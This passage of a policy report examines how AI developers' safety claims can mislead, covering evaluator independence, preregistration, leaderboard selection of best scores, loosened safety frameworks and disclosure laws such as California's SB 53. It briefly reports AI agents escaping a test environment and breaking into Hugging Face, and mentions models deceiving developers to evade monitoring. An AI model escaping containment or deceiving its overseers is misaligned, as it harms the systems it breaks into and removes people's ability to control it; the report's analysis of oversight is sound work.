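But full publicity can make an organisation less candid. If a developer admits that its model helped with cyberattacks in 18 of 60 attempts, journalists may report this as a scandal, while a competitor that never ran the test gets no bad press. After a few such stories, the developer may publish less and let its communications staff write the rest, making its statements less likely to cause bad press but also less informative. Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of media backlash could encourage developers to obscure safety information and evaluators to soften their criticism.

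A small group of experts can follow a complicated argument, question it in detail and hear an admission of doubt without sensationalising it. It can also read material that would help attackers if it were public. But the company usually chooses the group, and the members may know its staff socially, share its assumptions or hope to work there. If they all think alike, having several reviewers adds little protection for the public.

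The best arrangement is probably to give a small group of reviewers access to almost everything and to publish a great deal about the group. Readers would need to know who the reviewers were, who chose and paid them, what they could examine and where they disagreed with the company. They would also need to know whether the information withheld from the public was important to the reviewers' conclusions. METR says in its report on the four companies that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

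This arrangement fails if the company can block an unfavourable review in secret. It also does not justify keeping everything else confidential. A developer that must hide the exact prompts in a cyberattack test can still publish the number of attempts and successes.

### How AI evaluators compare with Gujarat's auditors

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Outside evaluators of AI developers |
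|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | Mostly the developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Philanthropists and AI companies |
| Who checks the auditor's work | The regulator, in principle | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | No standing body |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | Reputation |

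In most respects AI evaluation resembles the old system, but money matters less. Philanthropists cover part of the cost, so some evaluators can risk annoying a developer. Their main weakness is depending on developers for access to models. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report might lose access to the next model, and without early access it can do little useful work. A central fund for fees would not remove this pressure, because the developer could still refuse access. Evaluators would also need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

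Evaluators still get much less access than they want. The Decoder reported that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR argued that independent investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder for frontier AI than it was for auditors in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could do the same work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many specialise in one subject. If only two organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a lottery between them adds little variety, but it would still stop a developer from dropping the stricter one.

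Re-checks would be the easiest part to copy. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model. The comparison would have to allow for chance. If a model gives usable help 30% of the time, two honest teams that each make 60 attempts will get results more than 16 percentage points apart about once in twenty comparisons. Larger samples would make gaps of that size rarer.

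Paying evaluators for accuracy is more difficult when their findings depend on judgement. A second technician can re-measure the pollution in a chimney, but no measurement can prove that a risk was "very low but not negligible". If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a second team's judgement, both teams would have a reason to give the conventional answer. A sponsor could instead tie pay to accuracy on repeatable tests only, and not to broader judgements.

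Brundage and colleagues proposed an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. An industry levy or a fund run by a regulator would come closest to the Gujarat design. Insurers might pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but this would work poorly for disasters too large to insure.

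Honest reports alone might not have reduced pollution in Gujarat. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had ordered water or electricity cut off at about one factory in ten, so owners knew that a bad reading could be expensive. Most AI evaluations, by contrast, are voluntary, and a bad result carries no fixed penalty. The European Union's code of practice partly changes this, because developers that sign it agree to independent outside evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators. But developers find the evaluators themselves, so they can still look for a lenient one.

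## Fixing the test and the threshold before the result is known

A company's report can mislead readers even when an auditor has confirmed every number in it, because the company may have chosen which numbers to report after seeing them all. Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Before they know the results, researchers record in a dated document what they will measure, how they will measure it and what would count as success. Most of the evidence on whether this works is from medicine and psychology.

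### Ten variants and one score

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a new model, all equally good. Each would get 70% of benchmark questions right in the long run. The developer gives each variant its own random set of 400 questions. Luck moves a score on such a test by about 2.3 percentage points in a typical case (the standard error), because

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.023.

On average, the best of ten scores will be about 1.54 standard errors above the true figure, so the developer can expect to publish a score of 73.5%. One variant really did answer 294 of 400 questions correctly, but readers who don't know about the other nine tests will think the model is better than it is.

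| Variants tested | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.3% |
| 5 | 72.7% |
| 10 | 73.5% |
| 50 | 75.2% |

Suppose a competitor has a better model, with a true score of 72%, and tests it once. If the first developer also tests only once, its weaker model will score higher than the competitor's about 27% of the time. If it instead publishes the best of ten results, its model will score higher about 72% of the time.

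The developer could fix this by publishing all ten scores, or by testing the winning variant again on fresh questions and publishing only the new score, which would be 70% on average.

Researchers can get the same effect from one test by measuring many outcomes. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on each of ten independent measures, it has a 40% chance of looking effective on at least one. Researchers who then write as if the trial had been designed to test that measure are presenting a chance result as evidence that the drug works.

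In tests for dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer the lowest number. If the imaginary AI company's test plan had required a separate figure for cyberattacks split into harmless-looking steps, anyone comparing the report with the plan would have noticed that the team leader had pooled the results.

### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

American drug companies seeking approval for a new drug must report all their main trials of it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives the plan for each trial before the trial begins. A company therefore can't hide an unfavourable trial from the FDA, but it may never publish that trial in a journal. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the agency's files with the journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

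The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and only three were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every published article would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The published articles also exaggerated the drugs' average benefit by 32%. The files don't show whether companies withheld the missing studies or journals rejected them.

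In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had published all 15 positive trials and had accurately reported seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). The exaggeration of the benefit had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standard scale where the newer drugs' true effect was 0.24.

Six of the eight negative trials that doctors could not read about accurately were unpublished, and five of those six tested one drug, vilazodone. The other two appeared in a single article whose headline result was positive. The article changed the method of handling patients who dropped out, and it reported the individual trials' failures five pages into the results.

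In the meantime, journals had begun to require registration, and a 2007 law had made it compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major role. But lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have changed companies' behaviour anyway. The sample was also small, with only four drugs.

### Fewer successes after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their main measure before publication.

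Twelve of the 25 later trials also found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their researchers had been free to choose the main measure afterwards, at least 12 trials could have announced a success, or 48%, which is not far from the earlier rate. This is better evidence than the fall in the success rate, because it shows how much room for selection there was within the later trials.

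The fall could still have other causes. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing its trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out the explanation that later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, because about 60% used a placebo in both periods. But they could not rule out everything else that changed around 2000, and they say their study doesn't establish a cause. Only a comparison of similar trials run at the same time, some required to register and some not, could come close to establishing one.

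In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone has results, so the researchers can't choose their analysis, and the editors can't choose what to publish, based on the outcome. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44% of 71 registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary articles in the field.

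The 96% figure is hard to believe on its own. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only 80% of studies would succeed. But researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure about, so the format may not explain the whole difference in success rates.

Ordinary preregistration, without a promise to publish, seems to have a weaker effect. Researchers keep a good deal of freedom when nobody checks their plan and they don't have to publish the study. *Preregistration in practice* describes two comparisons from other work. In one, 64% of preregistered studies had positive results, compared with 79% of the rest. In the other, the figures were 48% and 66%. The paper's own comparison, of 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones, found no clear difference.

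### Switched outcomes and missed deadlines

For six weeks in 2015, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked every trial in five leading medical journals, 67 in all, against its earlier plan or registration (*COMPare*, 2019). In 58 (87%), the article left out planned measures or added new ones without saying so. The average trial contained more than five undeclared additions.

They sent the five journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. All five had publicly endorsed the reporting rules that the articles broke.

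Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed measure as correct if the article declared the change, because there are often good reasons to change a plan. The same rule is useful for companies' safety promises.

Results can also arrive late or never. The 2007 law requires many trials to post results on a public register within a year of finishing. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), found that only 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline and 36% had posted no results. Companies were more likely to comply than universities and other sponsors outside industry and government.

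FDA (2026) still found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers, and in March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. According to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, the agency had issued only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2013 and had not fined anyone. A register lets outsiders see that a result is missing, but someone still has to make the sponsor report it.

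### Private tests on a public leaderboard

In AI, the closest equivalent to an unpublished drug trial is a private benchmark run. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rate and rank the models, and developers advertise high rankings.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data from two million of these contests and found that some developers privately tested many unreleased variants and could publish only the score of the one they preferred. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed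 this.

To see how much luck mattered, researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also objected to a simulation that showed a large gain from private testing, because the researchers had chosen the spread between variants themselves. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after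 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

If the variants are equally good, a rough calculation gives a figure nearer to the company's. The two identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, so their standard error was nearly 11. The best of ten such scores would be about 16 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error falls to about 6 points, and the best of 50 would be about 14 points too high. These gains are much smaller than 100 points, but four other models fell within a gap of 17 points.

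LMArena also correctly pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that publishes its best score is exploiting that error. LMArena's better argument is that the advantage shrinks after release. If the selected score is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 new votes would reduce the error to about 7 points. Developers can also legitimately use private tests to find a variant that really is better, provided they release that variant.

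Meta did not do this with Llama 4. The version that reached second place on the leaderboard was an experimental one tuned to please voters, and the version Meta released to the public came 32nd. The leaderboard's operator said Meta "should have made it clear" that its entry was a customised model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The rules are now stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. A model that went through private testing gets only a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. Once a public test begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. Arena also lists the models it has retired and has logged every change of method since July 2025.

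Developers may still test many variants privately, withdraw them and receive the results in confidence. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and allow perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena instead corrects the winning score with new votes. That mostly solves the statistical problem, but readers still can't learn how many variants a developer tried.

### Standards for reporting AI tests

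Most AI test results come with far less information than drug trial results do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail that another team would need to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt or the limit on answer length. Only one organisation had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% margin about half the time.

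Reuel and colleagues built a public tool that gathers such results in a common format and flags what is missing. Their reporting framework includes preregistration, but the tool covers only what organisations publish after a test. It leaves earlier commitments to separate registers, which few developers use. *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that the places where AI researchers publish don't require preregistration and proposed that they should.

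A preregistration form for AI experiments has to cover some unusual choices, because trying another prompt takes almost no effort. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and which models they tried before settling on a plan, and to decide in advance what to do when a model refuses to answer. For example, if a model gives 30 harmful answers, 30 safe answers and 40 refusals, its failure rate is 30% when researchers count refusals as safe and 50% when they exclude them.

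In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried 11 set-ups on 14 existing models, registered their final plan on 25 March 2026, and ran the confirming test on the first suitable model released after that date. Because that model was not yet available when they registered the plan, nobody outside the company that made it could have adjusted a prompt to suit it. A developer can't use quite the same safeguard on its own models, but it could register its danger tests before it finishes training the model they will apply to.

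Governments are also working on standards. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the American standards agency, invited comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on questions their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In July an international network of government AI institutes published advice on good practice (NAAIMES, 2026), but the advice leaves out three things that claims about danger depend on heavily: attempts to break a model's safeguards, most of what is specific to testing AI agents, and the interpretation of results.

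### What safety frameworks fix beforehand

When a developer publishes a danger threshold, it commits in advance to how it will interpret its tests. In December 2025 METR compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Nine defined thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. All twelve explained how the company could update the policy.

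Small details of wording can decide whether a threshold ever applies. OpenAI's "high" threshold for biological weapons is meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because small gains can add up. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by three percentage points. No model seems to add much compared with the one before it, but with the fifth, a novice's chance is 15 points higher than it was with the 2021 tools.

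"Meaningful" is still a matter of judgement. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it thought these risks were not yet well enough understood for anything more rigid. xAI and Magic, a company that develops coding models, rely more on numerical benchmarks. Outsiders can check a number more easily, but a developer may pick one that has little to do with the danger. xAI also describes its thresholds as ones it "may utilize", which commits the company to very little.

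The European Union's code of practice asks companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company that follows the code has therefore always set its next threshold before its model reaches it.

### Promises that developers changed

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, promising to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did from version 3.0 of the policy. It now planned to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and to consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

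Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped alone, it said, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less than it had hoped, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any single company to put in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping its own training would not have helped anyone.

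Some of this was new knowledge, since in 2023 nobody had much experience of testing models against danger thresholds, and Anthropic could reasonably have expected clearer results. But the point about competitors was just as true when it made the promise. A promise to pause alone has value only if the company will keep it while competitors continue, so the fact that they are continuing is a weak reason to drop it.

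OpenAI had already allowed for a similar change in April 2025, when it updated its framework to let it reduce its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the reduction publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The same update removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, and OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its other rules.

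Stating in advance when a commitment may lapse is more honest than quietly abandoning it, because readers know the conditions from the start. But OpenAI itself decides whether those conditions are met, and if every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

By mid-2026 both companies had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. According to the Future of Life Institute, this would apply only if several large developers in different countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms each could verify. The companies had not specified what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The institute's reviewers called the retreat from earlier pledges a "moving goalpost" and said it had weakened safety frameworks across the industry.

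Readers have less reason to trust a standard that a company relaxes just before it has to meet it, even if the company has a good reason. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for models at its next level of danger, so that it no longer had to protect those models against theft by certain employees with access to the systems that process them. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. The company listed the change in its public log, and the change may have been sensible, since such employees are very hard to stop.

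### Late and missing system cards

A developer can also leave its threshold unchanged but delay publishing the evidence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It published the model's safety document about three weeks later, and critics said that first version lacked detail. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the document when the model became generally available. But the public was already using the model. In August, 60 British MPs accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before.

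In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. That may have been accurate, as OpenAI had stronger models at the time. But OpenAI decided what counted as a frontier model at a point when applying the label to GPT-4.1 would have meant more work for the company.

Three weeks is a short delay by the standards of drug trials, but a drug company cannot normally sell a new drug before the regulator has seen its results. An AI developer that publishes late asks people to rely on the model first and read about its risks afterwards. A developer could prevent both disputes by defining in advance which releases need a system card, for example any model that more than 10,000 people outside the company can use, and by publishing each card no later than the release. (California's SB 53 now requires large developers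 to publish a report when they release a new frontier model.)

### When a threshold may move

There is a good case for letting developers revise their thresholds. The early ones were guesses about abilities that no model yet had. Suppose a company decides that a model is dangerous if it answers 60% of a set of questions about viruses, then learns that a student with a search engine scores 65%. Keeping that threshold would trigger expensive safeguards for no benefit. Or the company might learn that attackers need far less help than it had assumed, and keeping the threshold would be reckless. A company that could never correct a mistaken threshold would also have a reason to promise as little as possible.

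A danger threshold has no effect until a model reaches it, which is also when the company has most to gain from moving it. If the company always moves the threshold in time, it can truthfully say that every model it releases is below the threshold, and the public will learn nothing from the claim.

Outsiders can get some idea of a company's motives from whether its changes loosen or tighten its rules. If the company were simply learning from experience, it should sometimes find that its rules had been too lax and sometimes too strict. If each were equally likely, the chance of five changes all loosening the rules would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. The original guesses may have been too cautious on the whole, so such a run proves nothing by itself, but the company should have to explain it.

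Four rules would let a company correct its thresholds and still be bound by them:

- It keeps a dated public log with the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each change.
- A looser threshold applies only to models that it has not begun to test.
- For a year after loosening a threshold, it reports results against both the old one and the new one.
- It can tighten a threshold alone, but needs approval from someone outside the company to loosen one.

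Suppose the imaginary AI company had set its threshold for cyberattacks at 25%, and the model gave usable help in 30% of attempts. Managers now believe, perhaps correctly, that 35% would have been a better threshold. Under these rules they must still treat this model as dangerous, but they can ask for 35% to apply to the next one. If they are right, the company loses some time on one release in exchange for a threshold that outsiders can trust.

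Existing practice covers part of this. Several companies publish logs, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish any important change to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification. Companies mostly still approve the changes themselves. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, the board approved changes after consulting a trust that helps choose the board's members. Outside approval would raise the problem of who picks the approver. But an approver who decides before the tests begin, as the reviewers of a registered report do, at least can't know which answer would suit the company.

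Developers may object that a public test plan would help attackers or let the questions leak into a model's training. They could deposit the full plan with an outside body and publish only its digital fingerprint, so that anyone could later check that the plan was unchanged. The outside body would have to number the plans and publish the count. Otherwise a company could deposit ten plans with ten different thresholds and reveal only the one that its model passed.

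## Laws against false and misleading statements

A company that publishes only its best test result or breaks a safety promise may be breaking the law. General laws on fraud, securities and consumer protection apply to AI developers as they do to any other business. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws specifically for frontier developers. These laws require some disclosures and penalise some false statements.

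### What a claim of deception needs

The requirements differ between laws, but nearly all come from the same short list:

- A statement. Silence alone is usually legal. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that merely keeping quiet does not break the main rule against securities fraud, but telling a half-truth may. The Court contrasted a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert.
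- Falsity or a misleading effect. As the cigarette makers learned in court, a literally true statement can be enough.
- Materiality. The statement must concern something that would matter to a reasonable customer or investor.
- State of mind. A company commits securities fraud only if it knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, doesn't have to prove intent.
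- Reliance and loss. People who sue for damages usually have to show that they relied on the statement and lost money. Government agencies usually don't.

Materiality is hard to judge when the danger is uncertain. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to consider both how likely an event is and how large its effect would be. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion knows of a flaw that has a 2% chance of causing a scandal that would halve its value. The expected loss is $100 million, so investors would probably want to know about the flaw even though the scandal is unlikely. Courts use this test as a guide and set no numerical cut-off.

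The imaginary system card says that a model refuses the great majority of requests for help with cyberattacks. That statement would be hard to challenge under these rules. It is literally true, since the model gave no usable help in 242 of 260 attempts, but it is misleading because it omits the 30% success rate of patient attackers. The staff who wrote it had never seen that figure, so a securities fraud claim would probably fail for lack of intent. The FTC would not have to prove intent, but it would have to show that the statement was likely to affect customers' decisions. These laws do little for the people most at risk from a cyberattack, who may be neither customers nor investors.

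### Opinions, forecasts and vague praise

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court said that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors about the speaker's reasons for holding it. The Court gave the example of a company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, "We believe our model is safe" could mislead investors if the company had run no serious tests, or if its own testers had concluded the opposite.

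Forecasts have extra protection. Since 1995, investors have generally been unable to sue a listed company over a forecast if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the company knew it was false. This protection does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. A promise can be fraud if the company never meant to keep it, but a later change of mind usually is not. A developer that sincerely promised to pause in 2023 and dropped the promise in 2026 would therefore be unlikely to be liable under the general law of fraud.

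Courts also ignore vague praise, such as "We take safety extremely seriously", because no reasonable person would rely on it. Lawyers call this puffery. These rules are sensible, but they make vague claims legally safer than precise ones. A company that says its safeguards are "industry-leading" takes less legal risk than one that says its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, although the second claim is far more useful to readers.

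### What regulators have punished so far

American regulators have brought a series of cases over "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI or what its AI can do. Three settled cases are typical.

Delphia, an investment adviser, said from 2019 to 2023 that it used AI to analyse its clients' data and pick investments. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. Delphia had admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used client data in this way, but it kept making the claim. It paid $225,000 in March 2024.

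Presto Automation sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The SEC settled the case in January 2025 and imposed no fine, taking into account the company's cooperation and poor finances.

DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

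None of the three admitted wrongdoing, and no court tested the evidence. The claims were also fairly easy to disprove, because the regulator only had to find out whether a tool existed, who took the orders or whether anybody had run a test. Proving that a developer has misdescribed a real model's dangers is much harder when experts disagree about those dangers.

### What California requires developers to publish

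California's SB 53 deals with such dangers directly. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large developers:

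- They must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It has to describe how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect unreleased models from theft and manage the risks of using their own models internally. They must review it every year.
- When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can contain this information.
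- They must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

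A developer may remove trade secrets and other sensitive details from its published documents. But it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it has removed and why. This description resembles the notice Lukas Finnveden suggested for AI models, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, which was mostly a voluntary promise before the law. The law does not set a minimum standard of safety. A developer must describe its approach to thresholds in the framework, but it chooses the thresholds itself. It must also disclose how far it used outside evaluators, though it does not have to use any.

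### Which false statements California bans

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such a statement about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban requires proof that anyone relied on the statement or lost money, so both can apply even when the people harmed are neither customers nor investors.

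A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances. The imaginary press officer's claim about the 99% filter was sincere, but a court could well decide that the company acted unreasonably by publishing it without asking its own testers. If courts read the exception this way, it would come close to the negligence standard Evans and colleagues proposed for AI systems. Courts might instead look only at what the speaker knew, in which case a company could protect itself by keeping its press office ignorant.

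The bans cover fewer subjects than they seem to, because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A cyberattack, for example, counts only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A person who gets a model's help with a cyberattack piece by piece is supervising the work, so the misleading sentence in the imaginary system card may fall outside the law. The law certainly doesn't cover an inflated score on an ordinary benchmark.

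The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft and loss of control count only if somebody is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that this did not trigger any duty to disclose. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models that are still in training or testing.

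A developer with less than $500 million in revenue is subject to the first ban, but the section on fines covers only large developers. The law does not cover a company that trains a model, even a very capable one, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

### A fine of at most $1 million

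The fine depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Since a large developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation is always less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. OpenAI said that by the end of 2025 its revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year, and $1 million is 0.005% of $20 billion.

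If a false safety claim brings in $50 million, a $1 million fine will not deter it even when detection is certain. The state would have to prove 50 violations to cancel the profit. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so a false sentence repeated in a system card, a blog post and three interviews might be one violation or five.

According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, the last rounds of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made the assessments of internal use confidential. The industry group TechNet was on record as opposing the bill unless it was amended, though the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

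California's older Unfair Competition Law may be a greater threat to a dishonest developer than SB 53. It bans deceptive business practices in general, and SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. The older law's maximum fine is only $2,500 per violation, but one campaign can contain many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related advertising law, for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the fine at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

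The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI, cites the Unfair Competition Law. Private groups can also seek a court order under this law. Four did so in November 2026 in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

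### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and made the act closely match California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the remaining differences minor but meaningful in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and its maximum fine rises to $3 million for violations after the first.

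Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It has the same fines as New York's law, and only the attorney general can enforce it (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) calls the three state laws an apparently coordinated set. The Illinois act's most important addition is a compulsory audit by an independent third party, which no other American jurisdiction requires. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The audit matters for honesty because outsiders would find it hard to expose a company's false claim that it follows its framework. But the audits and the duty to have a framework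 begin only in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act relies more on what developers tell regulators. Companies that sign its code of practice send their safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries when needed to reduce risk. The Act allows fines for giving regulators false or misleading information in response to a request. It has no specific ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk, although general EU consumer law forbids misleading advertising.

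| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| False or misleading statements | Finable | Finable | Finable | Finable if made to regulators on request |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes | Independent evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
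| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European penalty is $600 million, or 600 times California's. That is large enough to affect a company's decisions, but only when a breach is clear. The duty to report serious incidents depends on one disputed definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository, and the institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It recommends interpreting the definition according to its purpose and giving companies more reason to report voluntarily.

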